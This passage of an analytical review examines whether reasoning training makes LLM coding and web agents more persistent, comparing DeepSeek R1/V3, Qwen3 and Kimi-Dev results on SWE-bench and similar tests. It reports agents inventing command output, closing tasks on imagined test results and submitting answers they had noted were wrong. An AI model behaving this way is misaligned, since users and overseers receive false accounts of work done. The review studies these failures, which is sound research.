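DeepSeek's published benchmark scores for R1 show a similar pattern, with larger gains over V3 on contest problems than on changes to existing code. METR points out that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and by 38 percentile points on the contest site Codeforces. R1's lead was 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in existing software projects, and 3 points on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages.

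A contest problem resembles the problems R1 trained on, in that the question contains everything the model needs and a program checks the final answer. To fix a bug in an existing project, a model has to find the relevant files and make a change that works with code it didn't write. DeepSeek attributes R1's small gain on software engineering to the small amount of reinforcement learning it did on such tasks.

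DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose only post-training was reinforcement learning on reasoning, scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The final R1 scored 49.2%. Subtracting the 7-point lead over V3 that METR gives for R1 puts V3, an ordinary chat model, at about 42%, roughly level with R1-Zero. On Aider-Polyglot, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, far below V3's score of about 50%. Much of that deficit may be due to R1-Zero's poor instruction following, since Aider requires edits in a particular format.

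However, reasoning training had some effect on these tests. After a cold start on conversational examples, an intermediate version of R1 scored 39.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7% on Aider-Polyglot. Another round of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning, raised these scores to 44.6% and 25.6%. The next stage added supervised data that included code engineering, and Aider-Polyglot rose to 44.8% while SWE-bench Verified rose by only one point. The reasoning training therefore improved software engineering a little, but it included coding problems, so some of the improvement may be due to direct practice at coding rather than transfer.

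### Other reasons R1 may have done badly

Some of R1's failures may reflect trouble with the output format rather than with the task. R1 sometimes returned no command, or several when METR had asked for one. The scaffold ran the first block of code in a response and discarded the rest.

R1 also sometimes wrote a command in its chain of thought and then made up the output, although the environment had run nothing. An agent that treats an invented result as real sees no failure to recover from, so it may continue with a plan that has already gone wrong. This error may come directly from training in which R1 itself wrote all the text after the prompt. But V3 occasionally invented outputs too, so long reasoning can't be the only cause.

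METR says it made a moderate effort to get the best performance from R1. Less than a week of adjustments noticeably improved the agent on a separate set of development tasks, and METR expected that basic training for agent work could improve it significantly, so R1's 35 minutes is better read as a lower bound. The same caution applies to V3. METR had made only a basic effort with that model, so it's hard to argue that the scaffold favoured it.

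#### Removing the reasoning from the history

METR's choice most relevant to persistence was to delete R1's earlier reasoning from the history. As with the default Qwen3 templates, the history kept R1's previous commands and their output but not the reasoning behind them, which may have made debugging harder.

METR found that its changes to the scaffold, including the deletion of old reasoning, improved R1's performance on the development tasks. The file-lock experiments by Mouseli and Moayedi also suggest that keeping old reasoning matters much less than reasoning afresh at each turn. In their sixteen-turn episodes, fresh reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's rate of lock violations from 28.5% to 4.6%, and also keeping its old reasoning produced a much smaller further drop. R1 did reason afresh in METR's scaffold, so it kept the part that accounted for most of the benefit in those experiments.

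Old reasoning can even mislead an agent. In 21 of 75 cases where a later event made an earlier note wrong, Qwen3-8B moved a newly locked file, even though it reasoned again before acting. In all 21, the file's lock had changed at least once before, and the model concluded that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, labelling each event with its position in the sequence cut the errors from 26 to 13. The agent had all the information it needed but had trouble telling successive changes apart. It may have similar trouble with a program it has edited several times, and a longer record of old thoughts wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

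Even so, these experiments can't rule out that deleting old reasoning hurt R1. Old reasoning helped more in the longer episodes, and METR's runs could go on even longer. An agent in the lock task can also work out a lock's current state from the list of events, whereas an agent debugging a program may not be able to reconstruct why it suspected a function twenty commands ago. Deletion is therefore unlikely to explain R1's overall result, though it more plausibly explains some of its failed debugging.

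### What changed in DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's own later figures avoid some of these problems because they compare several models from one company. The DeepSeek-V3.1 model card includes figures for V3-0324 and R1-0528, updated versions of the two earlier models. V3.1 can run with or without a chain of thought, which DeepSeek calls its thinking and non-thinking modes. Terminal-Bench, in the last column, tests agents on command-line tasks.

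| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified, as agent | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 45.4 | 13.3 |
| R1-0528 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 44.6 | 5.7 |
| V3.1, non-thinking | 66.3 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 31.3 |
| V3.1, thinking | 93.1 | 74.8 | not reported | not reported |

Among the DeepSeek models compared here, skill at long reasoning was neither sufficient nor necessary for good performance as an agent. R1-0528 beat V3-0324 by 32 points on competition mathematics and 30 on contest programming, but as an agent it scored slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified and less than half as high on Terminal-Bench. V3.1 in non-thinking mode scored 25 points below R1-0528 on mathematics, but it scored 21 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and more than five times as high on Terminal-Bench.

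DeepSeek credits V3.1's improvement at tool use and agent tasks to post-training, without describing the tasks or saying how much of that training was reinforcement learning. METR had guessed that roughly this kind of training would help R1. But V3.1 also had a different base model, which DeepSeek had trained on an additional 839 billion tokens with longer contexts, far more than the original V3 received at that stage. An agent's history can become very long, so some of the improvement may come from handling long text better.

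The card also doesn't show how much a long chain of thought helps a model that has trained to use tools, which would be the most useful comparison here. V3.1 accepted ordinary tool calls only in non-thinking mode, though DeepSeek made an exception for web search. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, V3.1 in thinking mode scored 30.0% and R1-0528 scored 8.9%, although the two were nearly equal at mathematics. This comparison is uneven because DeepSeek ran R1-0528 through a predefined workflow, while V3.1 could search over many turns.

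The next version, V3.1-Terminus, continued the pattern on a smaller scale. DeepSeek describes further work on its code and search agents, and reports that scores rose from 66.0% to 68.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 30.0% to 38.5% on BrowseComp, though they fell by about four points on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. The LiveCodeBench score stayed within a tenth of a point, and the Codeforces rating fell slightly. These figures are evidence about the source of competence but only indirectly about persistence, because none of them measure what an agent does after a failure.

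### Evidence that reasoning sustains longer work

Some evidence points the other way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models could carry out a plan they were given. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be a failure to carry out the steps.

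If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of s = 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make an agent work successfully for ten times as long with no change in its willingness to continue, which is the simplest form of the competence hypothesis.

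Models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. To test this, they controlled what proportion of the answers in the history were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models answering without a chain of thought got worse as the proportion rose. This held even for DeepSeek-V3 and other very large models, which were almost perfect when the history contained no errors.

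Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In this test, models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were less affected by their own earlier errors over many turns. This setting is much closer to an agent's situation than a single mathematics problem is.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim to succeed at the task instead of continuing whatever pattern the text contains. Alternatively, the models may have treated each turn independently because their earlier reasoning was missing from the history. The second explanation has more direct support, because the models' chains of thought did not refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history also reduced the problem in models that weren't thinking. If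 it is correct, these models handled their earlier mistakes by ignoring them. An agent that is debugging can't ignore a failed attempt, because it needs the information in that attempt for the next one.

When Sinha and colleagues asked R1 and V3 to do many additions in a single response, R1 could carry out more than 100 steps, while V3 failed at four. But V3 had to answer without writing any intermediate steps, and non-thinking models got much further when prompted to reason first. So part of the gap comes from whether the model could write out its work. In METR's scaffold, V3 wrote a plan before acting, which may be one reason the two models had such similar results there.

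R1's 100 steps all took place in one response, with no tool output to interpret and no decision about whether to stop, so they are evidence of a long token horizon. The result with wrong histories may matter more for agents, since Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes also led to later ones in more realistic agent tests, including household tasks and online shopping. But their measure of task length counts a run as failed after any mistake, even one the model later corrects, so it doesn't measure whether reasoning training helps an agent repair its errors.

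## Reasoning models that think instead of using tools

METR's scaffold prompted R1 for commands at every step, but when tools are optional, a reasoning model can instead persist by working on the problem in its chain of thought without calling any. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that did this. It stopped calling tools even though they gave it a bonus reward for each call.

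### A bonus for each call

The study used three small open models from the Qwen family. Two were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained to follow requests but not specialised for long reasoning. The third, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, had already learned to write long chains of thought. All three could call a code interpreter, which runs a program the model writes and returns the output. The researchers trained them with a version of GRPO on about 30,000 problems, roughly three-quarters in mathematics and the rest in coding and science.

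If a model called the interpreter n times, its reward was 1 + 0.1n for a correct answer and −1 + 0.1n for a wrong one. The researchers capped the bonus so that the model couldn't profit from pointless calls, and they subtracted a penalty from responses that came close to the length limit. Leaving the cap and the penalty aside, a model that is right with probability q can expect a reward of

2q − 1 + 0.1n

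so one call is worth as much as five extra percentage points of accuracy. Training should therefore favour the interpreter unless each call costs the model more than five points.

Before training, access to tools can lower a model's scores by much more than that. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's scores on two years of the AIME, GPQA-Diamond (a set of hard science questions), and LiveCodeBench.

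| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 63.3 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 35.1 |
| With tools, before training | 17.9 | 16.3 | 44.3 | 23.0 |
| With tools, after training | 72.6 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 26.8 |

The untrained model scored 45 points lower on AIME 2024 with an interpreter than without one. It could do the mathematics, but it couldn't yet combine that ability with writing programs and reading their output. Training more than reversed the loss on mathematics, but on LiveCodeBench the trained agent still scored below the untrained model's 35.1% without tools. The researchers took that figure from elsewhere, so the test conditions may differ.

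### Why the calls disappeared

The instruction-tuned models were trained on examples of tool use (a cold start) before reinforcement learning. When Yu and colleagues gave the thinking model the same reinforcement learning without the cold start, its accuracy was high from the beginning, but it rarely called the interpreter. The average number of calls gradually fell to zero during training.

The model kept working on the problems in its chain of thought rather than giving up. The result also doesn't show that it avoids every kind of tool. The researchers cite earlier projects in which long-reasoning models used search engines well, and they suggest that these models call a tool when a question requires information they lack. A model can attempt a long calculation in its chain of thought, but it can't derive the date of an obscure event that way. On this account, the model avoids tools only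 for work it predicts it can do without them, which is often sensible.

The researchers conclude that long-reasoning models rely too heavily on internal reasoning, but the reward could also explain why the thinking model's interpreter calls fell to zero. If calling the interpreter lowered its accuracy by even a quarter as much as it lowered the instruction-tuned model's, the loss would outweigh the bonus and training would remove the calls. The calls may also have been too rare to reinforce, since GRPO provides no training signal about calling when no response to a question contains a call. The length penalty may have contributed too, since a model that fills most of its limit with reasoning has little room left for programs and their output. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, so the fall to zero is only weak evidence of a stubborn habit of reasoning instead of using tools.

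### What the tool examples repaired

Yu and colleagues then gave the thinking model the cold start it had not received, using 3,000 examples from a larger coding model that solved problems with a working interpreter. In these examples, the larger model chose which part of a problem to compute, checked intermediate results, and changed strategy after a failed attempt.

After this training, the thinking model used the interpreter actively, kept its strong reasoning, and improved much more during reinforcement learning than it had without the examples. But it finished only about level with the instruction-tuned model, despite starting with more reasoning training. If persistence in thought carried over to tool use, we would expect the extra reasoning training to give it a lasting advantage.

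The researchers attribute this to competition between old and new habits. In their account, an instruction-tuned model can develop reasoning and tool use together, and its responses can grow as both improve. The thinking model has to learn when to call a tool while cutting back the long internal reasoning that used to earn its reward, so work on one offsets gains in the other. This explanation fits the response-length curves in the two runs, but the evidence comes from one pair of 4-billion-parameter models. A length limit that constrains the more verbose model, or a ceiling on what a model of this size can do, would also narrow the gap between the two scores.

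The cold start also complicates any claim about transfer because its examples included recovery from failed attempts. If the thinking model later recovered from a failed program, it may have been imitating those examples rather than extending its habit of backtracking.

Another comparison in the study shows that chains of thought teach a model little about tool use. An earlier project, ReTool, made training examples by replacing the difficult steps in written chains of thought with tool calls and their results. Yu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on these spliced examples and, separately, on their own examples of real tool use. With tools, the model scored 16.3% on AIME 2025 before this training, 3.65% after training on the spliced examples, and 29.8% after training on the real ones. The researchers argue that the spliced examples show how to call a tool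 but not when or why to call one, or what to do next.

### More thought before fewer calls

The study's other main finding seems to point the opposite way. Among the instruction-tuned models, the strongest agents thought longer before each call, made fewer calls, and succeeded on over 70% of them. Weaker agents called the interpreter often and with little thought, and many more of their calls failed. Yu and colleagues call the two styles deliberative and reactive, and recommend the deliberative one.

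Long thought helped the deliberative agents but led the thinking model to abandon its tools. The two differed greatly in how much they thought and in what they had learned beforehand. The deliberative agents used no more than a few thousand tokens per round, according to a chart in the version of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* submitted to a 2026 conference. They had also learned from the examples to treat a tool call as the normal next step, so they used their thought to choose a good one. The thinking model had no such habit and thought instead of calling tools.

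The comparison covers two base models and three training recipes, so the deliberative agents may have been better trained, and better models write programs that run, whatever style they use. But the finding shows why the number of tool calls is a poor measure of persistence. Suppose a task needs three successful calls. An agent whose calls succeed 70% of the time makes about 4.3 calls on average, and one whose calls succeed 40% of the time makes 7.5. The second agent looks more persistent, although both continue until the task is done.

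### Software agents that stop on an imagined result

Ignoring the interpreter does little harm on a mathematics problem, but a model can't safely ignore the files and tests of a software project. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how reasoning models behave on software tasks, using 3,908 runs (4,018 according to the abstract) by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, all with the same scaffold.

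The researchers define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. Some agents wrote ever more elaborate plans but carried out little of them. Others issued a string of commands at once, writing each as if the one before it had worked. In a third pattern, which the researchers call premature disengagement, an agent ended the task based on what it predicted would happen, without checking. In one example, an agent facing an indentation error announces that it has found the fix and closes the task without applying it.

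An agent like this can persist in its chain of thought and still give up in the environment. It might propose a fix, imagine running the tests, find a flaw, and keep revising the fix until the imagined tests pass. It then stops because its goal appears to be met, and an observer sees a run that ended after two commands. If the agent instead imagines five approaches that all fail, it may report that the bug can't be fixed, even though it hasn't tried any of them.

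Training on mathematics could encourage models to think instead of using tools, because a model can finish a math problem by reasoning alone, but to repair code it also has to change the files.

More thought can't make up for information an agent never gathered. Suppose an agent writes patches for 100 bugs and 40 are correct. Of the 60 wrong patches, 15 contain slips it could notice on rereading, and 45 rest on a false belief about a file it never opened. Rereading can raise the number of correct patches to 55 at most, while running the tests once could expose all 60 wrong ones.

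#### How far the overthinking score can be trusted

Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run and score it from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without telling it whether the fix had worked. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5, which is 57% higher than the 2.2 averaged by the others, although they describe it as nearly three times as high.

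Models with higher overthinking scores also fixed fewer bugs. Much of this could be due to ability, since smaller models scored higher and would probably have fixed fewer bugs anyway. A comparison within one model is more informative. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs when set to low reasoning effort. When the researchers ran it twice on each bug and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%. So the score is correlated with failure among these runs, though a judge that recognises unfinished work would produce the same improvement.

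The score is much less useful as a measure of persistence. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that applies the same failed fix over and over gets the best possible score as long as it waits for the result each time. The instructions also group together stopping early out of overconfidence in a solution, which is a failure of self-verification, and stopping early because the agent believes the problem is beyond it, which is giving up. The published averages don't show how often either occurred.

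Several results also count against the idea that more reasoning means less action. R1 scored about the same as V3, in line with METR's finding that the two were nearly equal as agents. With high reasoning effort, o1 scored 2.4, slightly better than the 2.8 it scored with low effort. The interface made a larger difference than the effort setting. When o1 could use its built-in format for tool calls instead of commands described in the prompt, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The researchers doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because o1 gained only five points from it on a separate test of multi-turn tool use. Still, the model and its reasoning training were the same in both conditions, so much of the apparent preference for thought may be difficulty with an unfamiliar way of acting. METR had treated R1's habit of sending several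 commands at once as a formatting problem, while Cuadron and colleagues count the same behaviour as overthinking.

### Longer thought or more steps

The web-browsing experiments by Shen and colleagues test the choice between thought and action more directly. Their agent completed 14.8% of the WebArena tasks with no written reasoning and 23.8% with a short chain of thought before each action. Adding one round of forced extra thought raised this only to 24.8%. Adding one recheck of the page instead raised it to 26.1%, but the difference between these last two results is less than one task.

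They then tested whether training the agent would help, which prompting alone had left open. The agent attempted tasks, an automatic judge picked out the successful runs, and training made the actions in those runs more likely. They raised the step limit from 10 to 30 as training went on. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the success rate rose from 55.8% to 64.8%. As the limit rose, the agent took more steps, went back to earlier pages more often and started more new searches. It also thought less per step, although it was not rewarded for shorter thought.

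One task asked for the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with good reviews. Early in training, the agent kept returning to the first recipe it had found, which is perseveration. Later in training, it went back to the list and tried other recipes until one met all the conditions. It learned to backtrack this way by acting on web pages, and its chains of thought got shorter as it learned, so backtracking in an environment evidently doesn't depend on long reasoning.

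Training thus favoured longer deliberation in Yu's agents and shorter deliberation in Shen's, probably because the useful information was in different places. An interpreter can only compute what the model has already worked out how to ask, so it helps a lot to plan the question carefully. A web page can contain facts that the model could not work out by thinking, so looking is useful. The two studies also differ in their models and training methods, and neither tested its agents on the other's tasks.

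Taking more actions did not fix the agent's problems with self-verification. In one run, the trained agent had to find a code repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, noted in its reasoning that this "doesn't meet the criteria", and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning at each step might help.

### When acting switches the reasoning off

Amazon's *Portable Reasoning*, an undated account of the company's work on web agents, describes a model that failed in almost the opposite way to the thinking model that ignored its interpreter. It reasoned well in plain text but stopped reasoning once it had to act. Amazon's researchers put questions from standard tests into web pages, so the model had to read the problem on the page, click on a box and type its answer. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was high in text but collapsed on the page. The model would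 say that there was an input field and that it was about to type the answer, without working the answer out.

The researchers also ran versions with the question's text in the prompt, to test whether the model was merely misreading the page. They conclude that the model still had the knowledge but didn't use it in agent mode, and they attribute this to earlier training for efficient agents, which had encouraged short descriptions of the next click. If that is right, the reasoning was suppressed because the model had learned one style for text and another for web pages, not because of the format alone.

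This is what the format-bound hypothesis predicts, and the drop in Qwen3-4B's scores when it first received tools looks similar. But Amazon also trained the model by reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems presented as web pages, rewarding it only for a correct submission. It reports that the gap between the model's performance on text and on web pages shrank drastically, and that the model also improved on web-page questions in history, law and medicine. Reasoning transferred more readily between subjects on web pages than it had from text to web pages.

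In a later stage, Amazon added harder mathematics, coding and questions about charts and tables before training the model on full web tasks. The model wrote longer chains of thought and became more likely to backtrack when a deduction failed. On real websites it then dealt with pop-ups and checked the page before answering, whereas an agent trained only on web tasks tended to declare success too early. This is the best support in these studies for the idea that practice on checkable problems can make an agent more persistent, but it is also the least well documented, because Amazon publishes no scores and illustrates the difference with a few selected runs.

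### Thinking between tool calls

A model that reasons after every tool result has less opportunity to imagine the environment's responses instead of observing them, because each command returns a real result that its next reasoning step has to address. The thinking model in Yu's study began to work this way after its cold start, and this was enough to stop it from ignoring the interpreter.

The evidence on models from 2026 is indirect. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock experiments, fresh reasoning at each turn improved Qwen3-8B's actions and did not replace them. OpenAI was concerned that its long-running model persisted too much, not that it quit early, though the model's training for long tasks may explain that.

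Neither source reports how often an agent ends a task because of a result it only imagined. The o1 and R1 runs in the overthinking study date from early 2025 at the latest, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current models. An agent that reasons between tool calls can still stop too early, because it decides when to make its last call and can conclude in its final reasoning that a test it never ran would have passed.

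## Kimi-Dev: from single-turn bug fixing to multi-turn agents

In the study by Yu and colleagues, extra training in long reasoning gave a model no lasting advantage at using tools. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result for software repair. The model, developed mainly at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first learned to fix bugs in single long responses, then to work as an agent from a fairly small set of examples. The researchers claim that self-reflection learned in long chains of thought helped the agent use more turns and succeed over longer episodes. The claimed transfer is within one domain, since the model repaired code both before and after it became an agent.

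### Training on one response at a time

There are two common ways to have a model fix a reported bug. In an agent scaffold such as SWE-Agent, the model explores the project, edits files, runs tests and decides when to submit. In a workflow such as Agentless, a program follows fixed steps and prompts the model separately for each decision, such as which files to change and what the edit should be. The model answers each prompt in one response. A program can check many of these answers, so the workflow suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

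Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Base, an open base model with 72 billion parameters. They first trained it further on about 150 billion tokens of code data, a stage known as mid-training. About 50 billion tokens were finished code changes from GitHub, arranged in the workflow's format, and 20 billion were sequences of smaller changes with the developers' messages. Another 20 billion were synthetic, and the researchers gave these four times their natural weight, so they count as 80 billion of the 150 billion.

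The next stage was a cold start, which trained the model on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated for bug reports in two roles, fixing the bug and writing a test that reproduces it. The model learned from these examples to analyse a problem, revise its own work and explore alternatives.

The reinforcement learning covered only the editing step, because the model was already good at finding the right files. Each prompt contained the full text of those files. The model wrote one long response, and a program applied the edit and ran the project's tests. The reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. A test written by the model earned 1 if it failed on the faulty code and passed once the correct fix was in place. The researchers initially left out problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts, and brought some of them back as the model improved.

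Responses grew longer as accuracy rose and contained the kind of self-reflection DeepSeek-R1-Zero had shown in mathematics. In one example, the model finds the right fix for a matrix function early on, expresses doubt about it, works through a numerical case, and then reaches the same fix several more times. The tests ran only after the response had ended, so during this stage the model never read a test failure and tried again.

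To turn the model into an agent, the researchers trained it to imitate 5,016 recorded episodes in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used SWE-Agent to work on artificially created bugs. They did no reinforcement learning on multi-turn episodes.

### Why the workflow scored higher than the agent

The resulting agent fixed 48.6% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per bug and up to 100 turns per attempt. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49.0%. Yang and colleagues also report 60.4% for Kimi-Dev, but with the fixed workflow, before the model trained on any of Claude's episodes.

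In the workflow, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each bug. A program discarded tests that didn't fail on the faulty code, ran every patch against the rest, and submitted the patch i with the highest score

S_i = Σ_j FP(i, j) / Σ_j F(j) + Σ_j PP(i, j) / Σ_j P(j)

Here F(j) and P(j) count the checks in test file j that fail and pass on the original code. FP(i, j) counts the failing checks that patch i repairs, and PP(i, j) counts the passing checks it leaves intact. Suppose 10 checks fail and 50 pass. A patch that repairs 8 and leaves 45 intact scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which beats the 1.6 for a patch that repairs 9 but leaves only 35 intact.

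With one patch and one test per bug, the workflow scored 48.0%, about the same as the agent. The 12-point gap between the two headline figures therefore reflects the number of attempts and, like R1's best-of-32 score on RE-Bench, is not evidence of persistence.

The agent gained more from repeated attempts than the workflow did. It fixed 74.0% of the bugs in at least one of ten attempts, whereas the workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Running code and reading the results evidently enabled the model to fix more bugs.

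### Four starting points for the same agent training

To find out which part of the recipe helped, the researchers saved the model at four points and gave each version the same agent training. Because all four versions used the same scaffold and the same examples from Claude, this comparison is much cleaner than the one between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The last column of the table shows roughly where extra turns stopped helping much.

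| Starting point | Mid-training on code | R1's reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Returns diminish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no | no | no | around 50 turns |
| Mid-trained | yes | no | no | around 60 turns |
| Supervised | yes | yes | no | around 70 turns |
| Reinforcement-trained | yes | yes | yes | still improving beyond 70 |

#### How much agent training each version needed

Yang and colleagues varied the number of Claude's episodes from none to all 5,016. The reinforcement-trained version did best at nearly every amount. With 100 episodes, or about 8 million tokens, it matched the best score of the base version, which needed all 5,016, or about 400 million tokens.

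Most of that saving doesn't seem to depend on long reasoning. The mid-trained version performed worse than the two later ones with almost no agent training, but matched them after 200 episodes. The supervised version mostly performed about as well as the reinforcement-trained one, and did better before any agent training. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have fitted the model too closely to the workflow's format. That result slightly supports the format-bound hypothesis, though a modest amount of agent training removed the problem.

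The supervised version also got much worse at 200 episodes. The researchers suggest that it had memorised a narrow set of examples, while the reinforcement-trained version had learned skills that generalised better. But a dip at one point on a curve could have many causes, so it's weak evidence of a difference in skills.

The advantage also shrank on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent bugs, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The supervised and reinforcement-trained versions were ahead of the base version when there was little agent training, but the base and mid-trained versions came closer as agent training increased. In these tests, single-response training seems to have given the agent an early advantage more than a lasting change in how it works.

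#### Agent practice in the mid-training data

A further problem with comparisons to the base version is that mid-training included simulated agent episodes. These made up half of the synthetic data, or about 10 billion tokens, and were given four times their natural weight, so they accounted for about 40 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens. In these episodes, the model opened, searched and edited files through tools that imitated a file system but could not run code.

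The researchers had also written backtracking into the episodes. To strengthen self-reflection, they made the simulated agent open files unrelated to the bug and then inserted lines such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". Three of the four versions had therefore trained on backtracking in an agent's format before they trained on any of Claude's episodes. Any advantage over the base version could come from that earlier training rather than from single-response reasoning.

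Comparing the mid-trained version with the two later ones is safer, because the cold start and the reinforcement learning added training only on single responses. That comparison shows little difference in the amount of agent training needed after 200 episodes, but it gives more support for transfer in the use of turns.

#### What the turn limits can show

To test turn limits, the researchers gave each version all 5,016 episodes. They then capped the number of turns and counted a bug as fixed if any of three attempts succeeded. With each stage of training, the returns from extra turns began to diminish later, and R1's reasoning moved that point from about 60 turns to about 70. This is the main evidence for the researchers' claim that reflection learned in a chain of thought "may transfer to settings requiring extended multi-turn interactions".

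Long reasoning could produce this pattern by making the agent more persistent, but greater competence would produce it too. Suppose two agents each spend 100 turns on each of the same 20 bugs, all of which take at least 80 turns to fix. If one agent can fix six of the bugs and the other none, only the first agent's success rate rises after turn 70, although both were equally willing to continue. A success curve also can't distinguish an agent that submitted a wrong patch at turn 50 from one that repeated itself for another 50 turns.

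Episodes can also get shorter as an agent improves. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a newer Moonshot model directly on multi-turn coding tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks are to add new features to existing projects, the model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4% while the median episode fell from 150 steps to 98.

A fifth version would help as a control, trained on the same bugs for as long as the supervised one but on short answers instead of R1's long reasoning. Without it, we can't tell whether the ten extra turns come from the long reasoning or from further practice at repairing code. Gandhi and colleagues used a similar control in their Countdown experiments.

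### Separating the first fix from later repairs

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure reflection separately from skill at fixing bugs. SWE-Agent's prompt suggests five stages: reading the code, reproducing the error, editing the code, rerunning the test and checking unusual cases. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2, labelled each turn with its stage. The researchers then checked whether the project would have passed its tests if the agent had submitted right after its first edit, before testing it. They measured bug-fixing skill by the successes at this point, and reflection by the number of further successes by the end of the episode.

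The first measure rose from 484 for the base version to 605 for the reinforcement-trained one, and the second rose from 94 to 113. These counts are sums over three runs, or 1,500 attempts, which is why they can exceed the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The totals fit this reading, since 605 + 113 = 718 successes is 47.9% of 1,500, close to the agent's headline score of 48.6%.

| | Base | Reinforcement-trained |
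|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first fix | 484 (32.3%) | 605 (40.3%) |
| Still unsolved | 1,016 | 895 |
| Added by the end | 94 | 113 |
| Added, as a share of those unsolved | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| Solved at the end | 578 (38.5%) | 718 (47.9%) |

The increase from 94 to 113 understates the change, because the reinforcement-trained agent had fewer unsolved attempts left. As a share of unsolved attempts, its later gains were about a third higher than the base version's. Its remaining bugs were probably also harder on average, which makes the higher share more impressive.

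Even so, better first fixes account for most of the improvement. If the reinforcement-trained agent had repaired only 9.3% of its 895 unsolved attempts, it would have added 83 successes and finished with 688. About 110 of its 140 extra successes over the base version therefore come from better first fixes, and about 30 from a higher rate of later repair.

Competence probably explains some of those 30 as well, since an agent that writes better first patches should also write better second ones. Success at the first fix rose by a quarter. If the chance of a later repair also rose by a quarter, it would go from 9.3% to 11.6% and yield about 104 successes. The agent achieved 113, so only about nine would be left for reflection or persistence to explain. The assumption that both rates rise in proportion is arbitrary, but the estimate shows how easily bug-fixing skill could produce the result.

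Chance could also explain the gap between 9.3% and 12.6%. If all the attempts were independent, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors. But three attempts at the same bug are likely to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the sample is effectively a third as large and the gap is about 1.4 standard errors.

The researchers call their analysis of reflection coarse-grained because the later gains also include the effect of tests the agent writes along the way. Kimi-Dev was trained specifically to write tests that expose a bug. An agent with better tests would learn more often that its first fix was wrong, so it would have a reason to continue more often than a less skilled agent. The gains are also net figures, so an agent that repaired many failures but broke some correct fixes would look less reflective than it was.

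#### A bug that all four agents kept working on

*Kimi-Dev* describes one case that shows more directly what the agents did after a failure. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, objects of one class had gained an attribute they should not have, because one of the classes they inherited from lacked a declaration. The bug report did not identify that class. None of the 40 attempts in the fixed workflow found the right file.

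All four agents wrote a short script to reproduce the error, made a first edit that failed, reran the script and saw that the error was still there. The agents built on the base, mid-trained and supervised versions moved between several plausible files without reaching the right one. The reinforcement-trained agent tried to list every class in the inheritance chain, got a syntax error from its own command, and put the same check in a file instead. The output showed which class lacked the declaration, and the agent fixed it.

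The researchers present this as evidence that the reinforcement-trained agent reflects better than the others. It did recover from a failed command and a failed fix. But the other three agents also kept going after their first failure, and they tried different files rather than just repeating the same attempt. The successful agent had a better idea of what to check, which favours the competence hypothesis. This is only one bug, chosen because a single agent solved it, so it can't show how often persistence made the difference elsewhere.

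### Related results from 2026

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) questions whether single responses are the best preparation for an agent. It argues that teaching skills such as finding files and editing code separately leaves a model unprepared to coordinate them, because it never learns how the result of one step should shape the next. Its mid-training data instead keeps the steps together and adds episodes in which an agent ran real tests and read the results. With the same base model and scaffold, this recipe outperformed Kimi-Dev's while using 73.1 billion tokens instead of about 150 billion. Its best 72-billion-parameter agent solved 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that direct exposure to an environment's feedback is more efficient than training on single responses, though it doesn't refute transfer from them.

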